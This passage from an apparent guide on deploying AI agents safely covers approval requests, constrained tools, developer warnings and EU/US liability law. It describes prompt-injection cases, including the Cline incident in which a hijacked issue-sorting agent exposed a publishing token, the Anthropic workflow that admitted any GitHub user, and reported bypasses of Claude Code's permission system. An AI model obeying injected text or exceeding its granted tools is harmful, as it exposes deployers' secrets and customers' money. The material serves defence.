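The clearest candidates for approval are irreversible actions with serious consequences, such as making a large payment, deleting data that has no backup, or messaging someone new in the company's name. Approval remains useful for these actions even when the agent has read nothing hostile. Kolluri and colleagues point out that information-flow control stops injections but doesn't prevent mistakes by an agent that misunderstands its task.

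Many products ask for approval far more often than that. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools freely but asks before using any other. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests such a policy produces when agents do simple jobs on copies of GitLab and Reddit, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post. An ordinary agent needed between one and nearly four approvals per job on average. Their own agent, Prudentia, completed at least as many jobs without any approvals.

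Prudentia builds on FIDES but gives its model the security rules so that it can take them into account when planning. On AgentDojo, the researchers measured how many tasks each agent could finish without any approvals, and how many approvals it needed in total when there was no limit on asking. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | Tasks finished without approval | Approvals needed in total |
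|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only after reading untrusted text | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

On this view, strict controls reduce an agent's productivity less than the earlier results suggested. An unprotected agent looks productive on a benchmark partly because the benchmark doesn't count the approvals the agent would need in real use.

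Prudentia also reduces approval requests by letting users approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy, and the agent then carries out all ten without asking for ten separate approvals. But the user has to read the whole email carefully, because one wrong decision allows every action that follows from it. This option therefore suits short texts from familiar senders.

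The person approving an action needs to see exactly what will happen, including the recipient, the full text, the amount and anything that cannot be undone. Software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a model that has read hostile text may describe the call inaccurately. Kolluri and colleagues recommend also showing where the information came from and whether the source is trusted. For example, an employee who sees that an unknown customer's note supplied the address has a reason to look closer that "Send this message?" alone would not provide. Microsoft says the screen should also show who would gain access to any shared data.

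Even a well-designed approval request becomes less effective when users see it repeatedly. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Experience offers limited protection. In his later post, Willison recalls that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

The best measurement so far comes from the Anthropic study, in which testers reviewing a coding agent's commands refused only 13.6% of harmful requests. If the shop's employees refused the same share, approval would reduce 2.5 successful attacks a month to about 2.2. Kolluri and colleagues cite older research on how people become desensitised to security prompts, but they assume in their own experiments that people always approve the right requests and stop the wrong ones.

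A deployer should limit and monitor how many approval requests each person receives. An approver who has agreed to the last 200 requests may have seen 200 good ones or may have stopped reading, and the log looks the same in both cases. The deployer can check whether approvers are still reading by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they ought to refuse. Requests that nobody answers should expire as refusals, so that the agent doesn't gain permission just because the approver was busy.

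### The shop's email tool

The shop's managers withheld the email tool because a single call could send any text to anyone from the shop's address. Customers still ask the agent for return labels and copies of invoices about 600 times a month. Four standard messages would cover 540 of these requests, so the engineers build a tool that can send only those four.

The model supplies only an order number and the name of a template. The email software does the rest:

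1. It checks that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
2. It takes the email address from the order. The tool has no field for an address, and the software rejects any call that includes one.
3. It fills in the template with the order number, status and price, which come from the shop's own system.
4. It sends each template at most once a day per order, and no more than 100 emails a day in total.
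5. It refuses every other call.

The engineers leave the customer's name out of the templates. Anyone can type anything into the name field when ordering, so a fraudster could enter a stranger's email address, write a fake payment request as the name, and have the shop email it to the stranger. Without the name, the worst the fraudster can do is pay for an order and make the shop send the stranger up to four genuine but unwanted emails a day.

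The tool's rating for harm to outsiders falls from high to low, and the managers grant it to logged-in customers. An attacker who takes complete control of the model gains almost nothing from the tool. The engineers can also test the tool without the model by sending hostile calls directly to the email software and checking that it rejects them. Unlike an attack success rate, the results stay valid when the shop changes its model.

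The other 60 requests need a personal reply. The staff agent drafts each one, and an employee reads and sends it. The agent opens only one customer's record per session, so a draft cannot contain another customer's details. Software sets the recipient to the address on that record. The employee sees the address, the full draft and the parts of the record that the customer wrote.

Reviewing takes about two minutes per draft, or two hours a month. Approving all 600 emails would take 20 hours, and employees would soon start skimming. Once a week, the head of customer service adds a draft with a deliberate mistake, such as a promise of an unauthorised refund, and blocks it from reaching a customer. If employees miss two of these in a row, they go back to writing the replies themselves until the shop improves the review.

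## Writing documentation and warnings that deployers can act on

The shop's engineers could inspect their own tools to see which account each one uses and what it can reach, but most deployers buy or download an agent and know only what its developer tells them. They would struggle to discover that a file reader runs outside the sandbox, or that any app can pass the check on who may start the agent. If the developer leaves out such facts, the deployer has to guess the harm ratings and which tools are safe to grant.

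### What a developer should write down

A deployer first needs to know who may safely start the agent and whose text it may safely read. "Trusted users" is too vague because the deployer has to work out which of the platform's roles it covers, so the documentation should name those roles. For a coding agent, the rule might be that people who can change the code may start it but people who can only sort issues may not.

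The deployer also needs to know what each tool can do, which may be more than it is meant to do. Anthropic handles this well on the official page for its GitHub agent. The agent relies on three permissions, which let it change files, issues and pull requests. But the app deployers install also serves other Claude features and requests more permissions, and GitHub doesn't let anyone accept only some of them. Anthropic explains this and points organisations that want only the three permissions to instructions for creating their own app.

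Defaults matter because many deployers never change them. The developer should document each setting's default and which other choices can change it. For example, when Anthropic's GitHub agent runs automatically on an ordinary written prompt, it has no shell or GitHub access unless the deployer grants that access. If the prompt calls a skill instead, the agent can use whatever tools the skill's file lists. A deployer who knew only the first rule could add someone else's skill without realising that it gave the agent a shell.

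Some settings are dangerous only in combination, and usually only the developer knows which combinations. Anthropic's *Security* document warns about GitHub triggers that give a run access to the project's secrets. If a deployer also loads an outsider's proposed change into the agent's main working folder, the outsider's files are in the same run as those secrets. Anthropic shows two safer ways to arrange the files, so a deployer who needs the change can still use it.

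Anyone who publishes an attack success rate should also state the model version, the tools and safeguards in place, the attack channel, the number of attempts, and whether the attackers could adapt.

The developer should then describe what can still go wrong, in enough detail that a deployer knows what could happen, why, and what to do about it. The *Security* document does this when it warns that an attacker could recover a long-lived access token piece by piece over many runs, and recommends a token that expires when the job ends. Anthropic's list of advice for Claude Code users ends with a less useful reminder that "no system is completely immune to all attacks", which is true of all software and so doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

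Finally, the deployer needs to know how to switch a tool off, preferably before an emergency happens. Anthropic's instructions are to remove the workflow files, the stored secrets and the app. Anthropic adds that deleting a stored secret leaves the key valid, so the deployer has to cancel the key separately. A deployer who didn't know this could remove the agent after a key was stolen, and the thief would still be able to use the key.

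### Two developers compared

Anthropic's pages can be more specific than OpenAI's guide to safety in building agents because they describe one product, while the guide covers agents in general. Comparing them still shows what a deployer can and cannot learn from each.

| What the deployer needs | OpenAI's guide | Anthropic's pages on its GitHub agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the agent | Not covered | Exact rules for people, bots and scheduled runs |
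| Each tool's real permissions | General advice to be careful with access | A list, including permissions the agent doesn't use |
| Defaults | Advice to keep approvals on | Stated for the main settings |
| Unsafe combinations | Outside text in developer messages or tool calls | Several, some with a safer arrangement |
| Tested success rates | None | None |
| Remaining risk | Stated in words | Stated in words |
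| How to switch it off | Not covered | Step-by-step removal |

Both companies publish success rates for their models elsewhere, but a deployer would have to guess how those apply to an agent with different tools.

Some of OpenAI's advice is hard to apply to a tool like the shop's. For an agent that offers a refund it shouldn't, the guide recommends better prompts, with clear policies and examples, as the best remedy. That passage is about misunderstandings, which clearer prompts probably reduce. But a shop that relied on prompts alone would have no spending cap when a visitor set out to deceive the agent.

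OpenAI also advises having end users confirm every operation, including reads. This gives little protection in a public chat, where the end user may be the attacker. In June 2026, the guide still recommended GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for their resistance to injections, although OpenAI had released newer models. A dated success rate for injections would have let readers judge whether that advice was still good.

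### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best survey of current practice. They looked for 45 kinds of public information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself, rather than only its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
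| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| A documented sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reward or reporting scheme for security flaws | 18 |

Eight of the 45 kinds of information concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found nothing for 135 of these, or 56%. They found nothing for only about 8% of the entries on other subjects, such as prices, features and company details, so the developers were clearly able to document their products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the results, calls basic safety disclosure "dangerously lagging".

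According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any published safety tests of the agent itself. A test of the model alone leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that determine what a hijacked agent can do.

Business platforms, which companies use to build agents like the shop's, did worst. Two-thirds of their safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building customer-service and marketing agents, reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security but gives deployers no methods or results. Staufer and colleagues observe that the companies selling these platforms cannot foresee every use, and that much of the responsibility for safety passes to their customers, even though customers cannot inspect the model.

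These counts cover only public information, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figures are also nearly a year old, and some developers have probably published more since.

The Index records whether information exists, which is easier to check than whether it is accurate. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, but during the same months Anthropic distributed an example file for Claude Code's GitHub agent that left projects open to attack.

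### The example file that admitted everyone

Busy public software projects receive more bug reports than their maintainers can easily sort, and an agent can label them. Strangers write most of these reports, but by default Anthropic's GitHub agent starts only for people with write access. The deployer can change this by listing other accounts in a setting, or by entering an asterisk there to admit every GitHub user.

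By 15 October 2025, Anthropic had marked the setting "RISKY" in its *Security* document. In the warning, which RyotaK quotes in full, Anthropic called the setting a significant security risk and reserved it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as one that labels issues and has permission only to change them.

Anthropic also published an example workflow for labelling issues that contained the asterisk, with a comment saying the setting was required if people without write access create issues. Anyone who copied the file saw the word "Required" next to the setting, but had to open a separate document to see the word "RISKY". RyotaK reports that many projects copied the configuration from the example. Anthropic had also used it on its own Claude Code project.

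A team that copied the file to label issues may have followed the warning, which allowed that use. RyotaK gives three reasons why it was still unsafe. Permission to change issues includes permission to edit or delete what other people wrote, so a stranger who gained it could alter a trusted person's request to the agent. The agent also holds a key to Anthropic's paid service, which is worth stealing even if the agent can do little else. By default, the agent also posted a summary of its work on a public page, which gave strangers a way to get secrets out.

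RyotaK reported the problem on 17 January 2026, five days after reporting the separate flaw that admitted any GitHub App. By then, another company had been running a similar workflow for almost four weeks.

### What happened at Cline

Cline makes a coding assistant that programmers install on their own computers. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what went wrong. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent to sort incoming issues. It ran on Anthropic's GitHub agent, could be triggered by any GitHub user, and could run shell commands.

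The workflow's GitHub permissions were close to those in Anthropic's example of an acceptable use. It could read the code and change issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, the shell made a hijacked agent far more useful to an attacker. The workflow also shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline's software, so an attacker who controlled the issue-sorting agent could reach the credentials for publishing releases. Anthropic's warning emphasized permissions, and a deployer who checked only those would have missed this connection.

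The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong publishing token. The exposed token still worked, although the management page the team checked showed no active tokens.

On 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a security blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once.

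Rizwan considers the harm low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker changed nothing else. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware, and Cline had no control over that choice.

Rizwan doesn't say whether anyone at Cline had read Anthropic's warning. If they had, its example might have reassured them about their permissions. Rizwan's description of the mistake would have made a better warning. He writes that giving a model a shell in such a workflow, where it reads untrusted text, is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This applies the stranger test to one setting, and a deployer can understand it without knowing what prompt injection is.

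Cline has removed its issue-sorting agents and will give any future ones read-only access and no shell. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one no longer works instead of relying on the management page.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Most of Anthropic's changes were to the software. Anthropic made the agent ignore text edited after the trigger and turned off the public summary by default. It also wrote a replacement for a command that looks up issues. The new command accepts only an issue number, so it cannot send data elsewhere.

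Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) notes that secrets are automatically removed from the shell's environment when a deployer admits people without write access. RyotaK's timeline lists several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April. By June, he had reported about 50 flaws that let attackers get past Claude Code's permission system. He advises deployers not to use the setting that admits people without write access.

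Anthropic revised the text more slowly. By 10 June, its *Security* document recommended temporary tokens, a minimal list of tools and limits on how often the agent may run certain scripts. Anthropic also acknowledged there that removing secrets reduces the risk without eliminating it. But the document still included the same example of an acceptable use, an agent that labels issues and has permission to change them. RyotaK had published an explanation of why that was unsafe nine days earlier.

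The label is also missing from a page where deployers are likely to look. In March, Anthropic marked the setting "RISKY" in its full list of options, but in November the official page for the GitHub agent described it, with no warning, as a way to admit "specific users" who lack write access. Admitting named people is much safer than admitting everyone, and the page does refer readers to the *Security* document for guidance. But someone who reads only that page would not learn that the setting removes the agent's main protection.

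Anthropic's developers also considered going beyond a label by requiring deployers to acknowledge the risk. A change to the code and the *Security* document, dated 13 January 2026, would have stopped the agent from running with the asterisk unless the deployer had set a second option for this purpose. The June version of the document explains the asterisk but doesn't mention a second option, so Anthropic apparently never released the change.

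The acknowledgement might not have achieved much anyway. The same change added it to the example workflows, so anyone who copied an example would have acknowledged the risk without reading about it.

### Whether people follow warnings

The GitHub case shows that a warning can fail even with expert readers. Anthropic's own staff could easily have read the company's warning, but they still admitted everyone to the company's own project, perhaps because the text described issue labelling as fine. The case can't show how often warnings work, because the projects that admitted everyone are visible but nobody can count the deployers who read "RISKY" and left the setting alone.

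The problem with Microsoft's warnings about agents in Windows was different. It was unclear what readers should do about them. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* warned of indirect prompt injection through documents and text on the screen. Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* gives the same warning and mentions stolen data and installed malware as possible results.

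Press coverage followed about a month after the October post. BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* said in its headline that the feature "can install viruses", and quoted Microsoft's advice to enable it only "if you understand the security implications". TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* also found the injection risk worrying, but noted that Microsoft had been discussing such attacks since the previous year and had designed the features with them in mind.

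TechRadar's point is fair, since an honest warning doesn't mean a product is worse than its rivals. If frank warnings lead only to alarming headlines, other developers will be tempted to make theirs vaguer. But Microsoft's advice was still poor. People who don't understand a feature's implications may not realise that they don't, and the advice includes no steps they could take, such as keeping certain files where the agent can't access them.

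The warning may also not reach many of the people it concerns. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* reports that the warning appears during setup, and that the features are then on for everyone who uses the computer. One family member could accept the risk for all the others. Microsoft leaves the features off by default, which probably protects more people than the warning does because it also covers those who never open the settings.

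OpenAI has tried to make its warnings more consistent. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features, mostly ones that connect to the internet. For example, when a programmer gives the coding agent Codex internet access, the settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what will change, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. The programmer can also use that screen to restrict the agent to certain websites and types of request.

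This design avoids several of the faults in the GitHub case. People see the label when they choose, they can reduce the risk on the same screen, and the list is short enough for the label to stand out. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it decides the protections are good enough for general use. That should keep the label meaningful, but the company has not announced what standard a feature must meet. A published attack success rate would let a deployer check the decision.

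The announcement has no data on whether people who see the label act differently. OpenAI could find out by comparing how often people shown the label and people not shown it restrict Codex's internet access.

### When a safe default is better

A safe default protects even deployers who don't read the documentation. When Anthropic stopped posting the public summary by default, it closed that leak for every project that had the new version and kept the default setting, including those whose owners had never heard of the problem. A warning would have helped only the owners who found it, understood it and had time to act.

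Safe defaults help less when the deployer needs the dangerous setting. A project that wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports has to let strangers' text reach a model. If the only choices are to keep strangers out or to let anyone use an agent with shell access, some projects will choose the second despite any warning.

The developer can help these deployers most by giving them a safe way to do the job. For example, a model with no tools could choose one label for each issue from a fixed list, as in OpenAI's advice on structured outputs, and an ordinary program could apply the label.

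Developers should also review their examples as carefully as their software, because deployers run the examples too. Anthropic tells deployers to copy its main example file and describes it as "a working workflow, not just an example". People will reasonably treat the other files in the same folder as working workflows too.

A developer can also make a dangerous choice harder to make by accident. A setting that accepted only named accounts would have kept the asterisk out of the example. OpenAI's Codex agent similarly requires deployers to name each custom bot. Another option is an automatic check. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes one for a linter, a program that looks for known mistakes in code. The check reports the asterisk as a high-severity problem in workflows that use agents from Anthropic, GitHub or OpenAI. Unlike a warning in the documentation, it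 catches the asterisk in a file that somebody copied without reading. But it protects only projects that run this linter, so it would be better for the developer to build the check into the agent.

Written warnings are still necessary where the right choice depends on something only the deployer knows. Anthropic could not have known that Cline's issue-sorting job shared storage with its release job, and it cannot judge how much money a shop can afford to lose. The warning should tell the deployer what to check and how to act on the result. The developer should correct the warning as soon as someone shows that it is wrong, because a mistaken assurance of safety can do more harm than no warning.

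### A warning for the refund tool

Two other shops that use the same payment software ask whether they can have the online shop's refund tool. If the managers agree, the shop becomes a developer as well as a deployer. They draft a warning:

> Warning: AI agents can make mistakes and may be vulnerable to prompt injection. Enabling refunds for untrusted users is risky and requires appropriate safeguards and limited permissions.

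All of this is true, but another shop's owner could not tell from it whether her customers are "untrusted", which safeguards are appropriate or how much she could lose. The engineers replace it with a text that appears beside the switch:

> If you turn this on, logged-in customers can ask the agent for refunds, and some may talk it into refunds you do not owe. You could lose up to €200 per order, and up to your daily limit (€200 unless you raise it) every day until someone stops the theft. Do not turn this on for visitors who have not logged in. Do not give the same agent a tool that can edit orders. To stop refunds at once, switch off "Agent refunds" in the payment software, because telling the agent to stop is not enough.

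A link leads to the details that a deployer needs for its own risk assessment.

| Entry | Refund tool |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Logged-in customers, for their own orders |
| What it can do | Refund each order once, up to the price paid and never more than €200, to the card used for the purchase |
| Defaults | Off; €200 a day after a shop turns it on |
| Unsafe combinations | Any tool that can edit orders or payments, because the refund checks rely on those records; any change that lets the model supply the customer number |
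| Test results | Chat: no successes in 600 attempts, made up of 60 different attacks repeated ten times each. The true rate could still be as high as 5%. Order details: 4 successes in 100 attempts; the agent no longer reads these fields |
| Test conditions | An earlier version without a login, tested with the shop's own model and instructions; repeat the test if yours differ |
| Remaining risk | A dishonest customer may get a refund and keep the goods. A thief who uses the whole limit can take two days' worth before refunds switch off automatically; one who stays just below it can take more |
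| Switching it off | One setting in the payment software; staff must then handle all refunds themselves |

The engineers require a shop that wants a higher limit to type in the new daily amount and the name of the person who is responsible for any loss, instead of ticking a box. The software leaves out both entries when someone copies the settings to another shop, so each shop has to make its own decision.

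They also test the text before releasing the tool. Five employees of the other two shops each set up a practice copy using only the warning and the table. Four set it up safely. The fifth turns off refunds for customers who ordered without an account, because she isn't sure whether opening a one-time link from an email counts as logging in. It does, for that one order, so the engineers add a line saying so.

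## Legal duties to warn and liability for harm

The shop's engineers wrote a warning for their refund tool to help other shops use it safely. The law increasingly requires developers to provide such information. After a theft, a court may have to decide whether a good warning shifts the cost to the deployer who ignored it. The answer depends on the kind of loss, who suffered it and the terms of the contracts. As of December 2026, some of the relevant European rules have only just begun to apply and others start in 2027 or 2028. American courts still rely mostly on principles they developed for machines and chemicals.

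### What the AI Act requires

The strictest parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, cover "high-risk" systems. An agent's job, not the power of its tools, determines whether it is high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk areas. A recruiter's agent that scores CVs would therefore normally be high-risk, while a support agent that can read 80,000 customer records would not.

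Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must give deployers instructions for use. According to the European Commission's official online text, *Article 13*, these must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested and that a deployer can expect, along with anything known or foreseeable that could affect it. They must also describe risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer who knew that hidden text in a CV could change the CV's score would find it hard to justify leaving that out. But Article 13 doesn't mention prompt injection or prescribe a test, so a developer might try to comply by reporting a flattering result from tests against a fixed list of old attacks.

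The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities.

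Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. The Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, and attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Until those dates, a deployer that ignores a developer's instructions does not breach Article 26, although it may have to pay compensation under other laws.

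Article 53 has applied since August 2025 and covers general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. Developers of these models must give companies that build them into their own systems enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The shop can rely on this duty because it built its agent on such a model. If it had bought a finished agent, it would depend on what its supplier passed on.

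The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of that information, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policies and how it interacts with other software. It does not list attack success rates. A builder could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without them, but the developer could reply that lawmakers would have listed them if they had wanted them. The European Commission's *Article 53* also exempts freely licensed models with published weights, unless they pose "systemic risk". Builders may therefore get the least information about open models, which did much worse than the leading closed ones in Gray Swan's injection tests.

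According to the European Commission, a transparency rule has required developers since 2 August 2026 to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The shop's chat window therefore has to identify the agent as an AI, but the shop doesn't have to tell visitors what the agent could do if a stranger took control of it.

### Security information for software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of software, regardless of its function. Manufacturers will have to tell users about any known or foreseeable circumstance, including foreseeable misuse, that may create a significant cybersecurity risk. They will also have to explain how to set the product up securely and take it out of service. If they sell a component, they will have to give the company that builds it into another product the information it needs to meet the security requirements.

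The Act also requires the product itself to come with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. A coding agent that gave every stranger a shell by default would probably break the rule on default settings, even if the manufacturer warned in the manual that the setting was risky.

A coding agent that people buy and install falls under the Act. A chatbot that runs only on a company's website generally doesn't, because the Act covers cloud services only when they support a product's functions. The Act also excludes free software that doesn't earn its makers money.

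Most of these requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. When manufacturers learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they must notify the authorities and affected users and, where necessary, tell users how to protect themselves. This duty begins only once an attack is under way, so a private report like the one Cline left unanswered for more than a month would not trigger it.

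### The new Product Liability Directive

Those laws set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines when a company has to compensate people harmed by a defective product. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

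The directive covers products that first reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one, until a correction in May 2026 fixed it. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update can make an older agent count as a new product. People sue under the national laws that implement the directive. EU countries had to pass these laws by 9 December 2026, and residents of a country that is late may have weaker claims in the meantime.

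Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, final text before publication), software is now clearly a product, even when people use it through the cloud. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts in interpreting it, treat AI developers as manufacturers. A deployer can also become a manufacturer by putting its own name on an agent, developing one for its own use, or substantially modifying somebody else's.

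A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider the instructions and the foreseeable uses, but under the recitals a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A developer could easily foresee that deployers would copy its own example file, as many did with the workflow that contradicted Anthropic's warning.

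Several other provisions favour the injured person. A company's liability is not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, for instance by exploiting a security flaw, and no contract can limit what the company owes the injured person. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI system works internally.

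Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly for years. A discoverable defect falls outside the defence even if nobody could have fixed it. A developer can still argue that the public isn't entitled to expect an agent to resist every injection when no model can. A court might accept that and still find that people are entitled to expect spending limits and other controls outside the model.

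The directive's main weakness for victims of hijacked agents is that it covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, which are the most likely results of misuse for most agents. A customer may have a claim under the directive if a hijacked agent deletes her family photographs, but she has to rely on data-protection law if it leaks her address.

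| EU rule | Applies from | What it means for the shop's public agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Nothing, because customer support is not a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Visitors must know they are talking to an AI |
| AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | The model's developer owes the shop information, unless the model is exempt |
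| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Probably nothing while the agent runs only on the shop's website; selling the refund tool as software could change that |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | The shop may count as the manufacturer of a new or substantially modified version, but wrongful refunds are not a covered loss |

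### The American duty to warn

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts often draw on a summary by the American Law Institute, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under the Restatement, a product can be defective because its maker left out a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. The warning has to be clear enough to act on, and the injured person normally has to show that a better one would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the deployer ignored a clear warning.

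A claim about the product's design can still succeed. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger should do so rather than only warn about it. The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent label warning against this, and the tyre exploded. The manufacturer still had to pay because the jury could find that a safer design was available.

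An agent's developer could face the same argument over a dangerous setting. If the software could have accepted only named accounts, or refused to combine two tools, a "RISKY" label may not be enough. The injured person would still have to show that the safer design was practical and would have prevented the harm. The developer could reply that blocking the combination would make the agent useless for legitimate customers, which is McKerchar's objection to strict security rules.

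Courts disagree about whether these rules apply to software. Courts developed them for physical goods and have been reluctant to extend them to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court refused to treat a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants as a product under New Jersey law.

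A federal court in Florida took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought by a mother whose teenage son had died after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge allowed product claims about the app's design to proceed, distinguishing them from claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. This distinction would probably help the victims of a hijacked agent, because a transfer of money is an action rather than an idea, and their complaint would concern the tools and checks around the model. But *Garcia* was an early ruling on whether the case could go forward, and it doesn't bind other courts.

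### Whether a skilled deployer needs a warning

A developer may argue that a professional deployer knew of the danger. California's Supreme Court accepted such a defence in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), where a trained air-conditioning technician sued over gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him of a risk that people with his training knew or should have known about.

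The defence applies better to general knowledge than to the details of one product. A security engineer should know that an agent can follow instructions hidden in a web page, but she can't be expected to know about flaws like those in Anthropic's GitHub agent unless the developer tells her. The owner of a small shop may not know about either danger.

The deployer's knowledge also does little to protect its customers, who never see the developer's documentation. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave a warning to a knowledgeable buyer only if the supplier actually relied on the buyer to pass it on and had good reason to. A developer who has seen many deployers switch on a dangerous setting without telling their users would struggle to meet that standard.

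### Whether a company can blame its agent

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the website, which said that passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

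In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was right and another wrong. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Other courts need not follow this small-claims decision, and nobody had attacked the chatbot. Still, its reasoning makes it hard for a deployer to argue that a public-facing agent is a separate party, or that a correct statement elsewhere on its website excuses the agent's error.

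California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so after a prompt injection a deployer can still blame the attacker or the developer. The claimant would answer that an attack described in the agent's own documentation was foreseeable. The cautious advice from the six cyber agencies is not binding, but the claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

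A 2026 dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerned whose permission an agent needs. In March, a federal judge in California provisionally barred Perplexity's Comet browser from using customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon would probably succeed in arguing that Comet needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The case shows that a developer can face a claim over what its agent does at a user's request, though it did not involve hijacking.

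### What a contract can change

Contracts between developers and deployers often cap the developer's liability, for example at a year's fees. They may also require the deployer to follow the documentation and to cover claims that result from not following it. Some obligations to cover claims have no cap, such as the one OpenAI requires for misused credentials.

Such terms bind the companies that agreed to them. A customer who never signed the developer's contract can normally still sue the developer for whatever the law allows, and the contract then determines which company bears the final cost. Courts may also refuse to enforce a liability cap. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Companies can usually still limit their liability to each other for ordinary carelessness.

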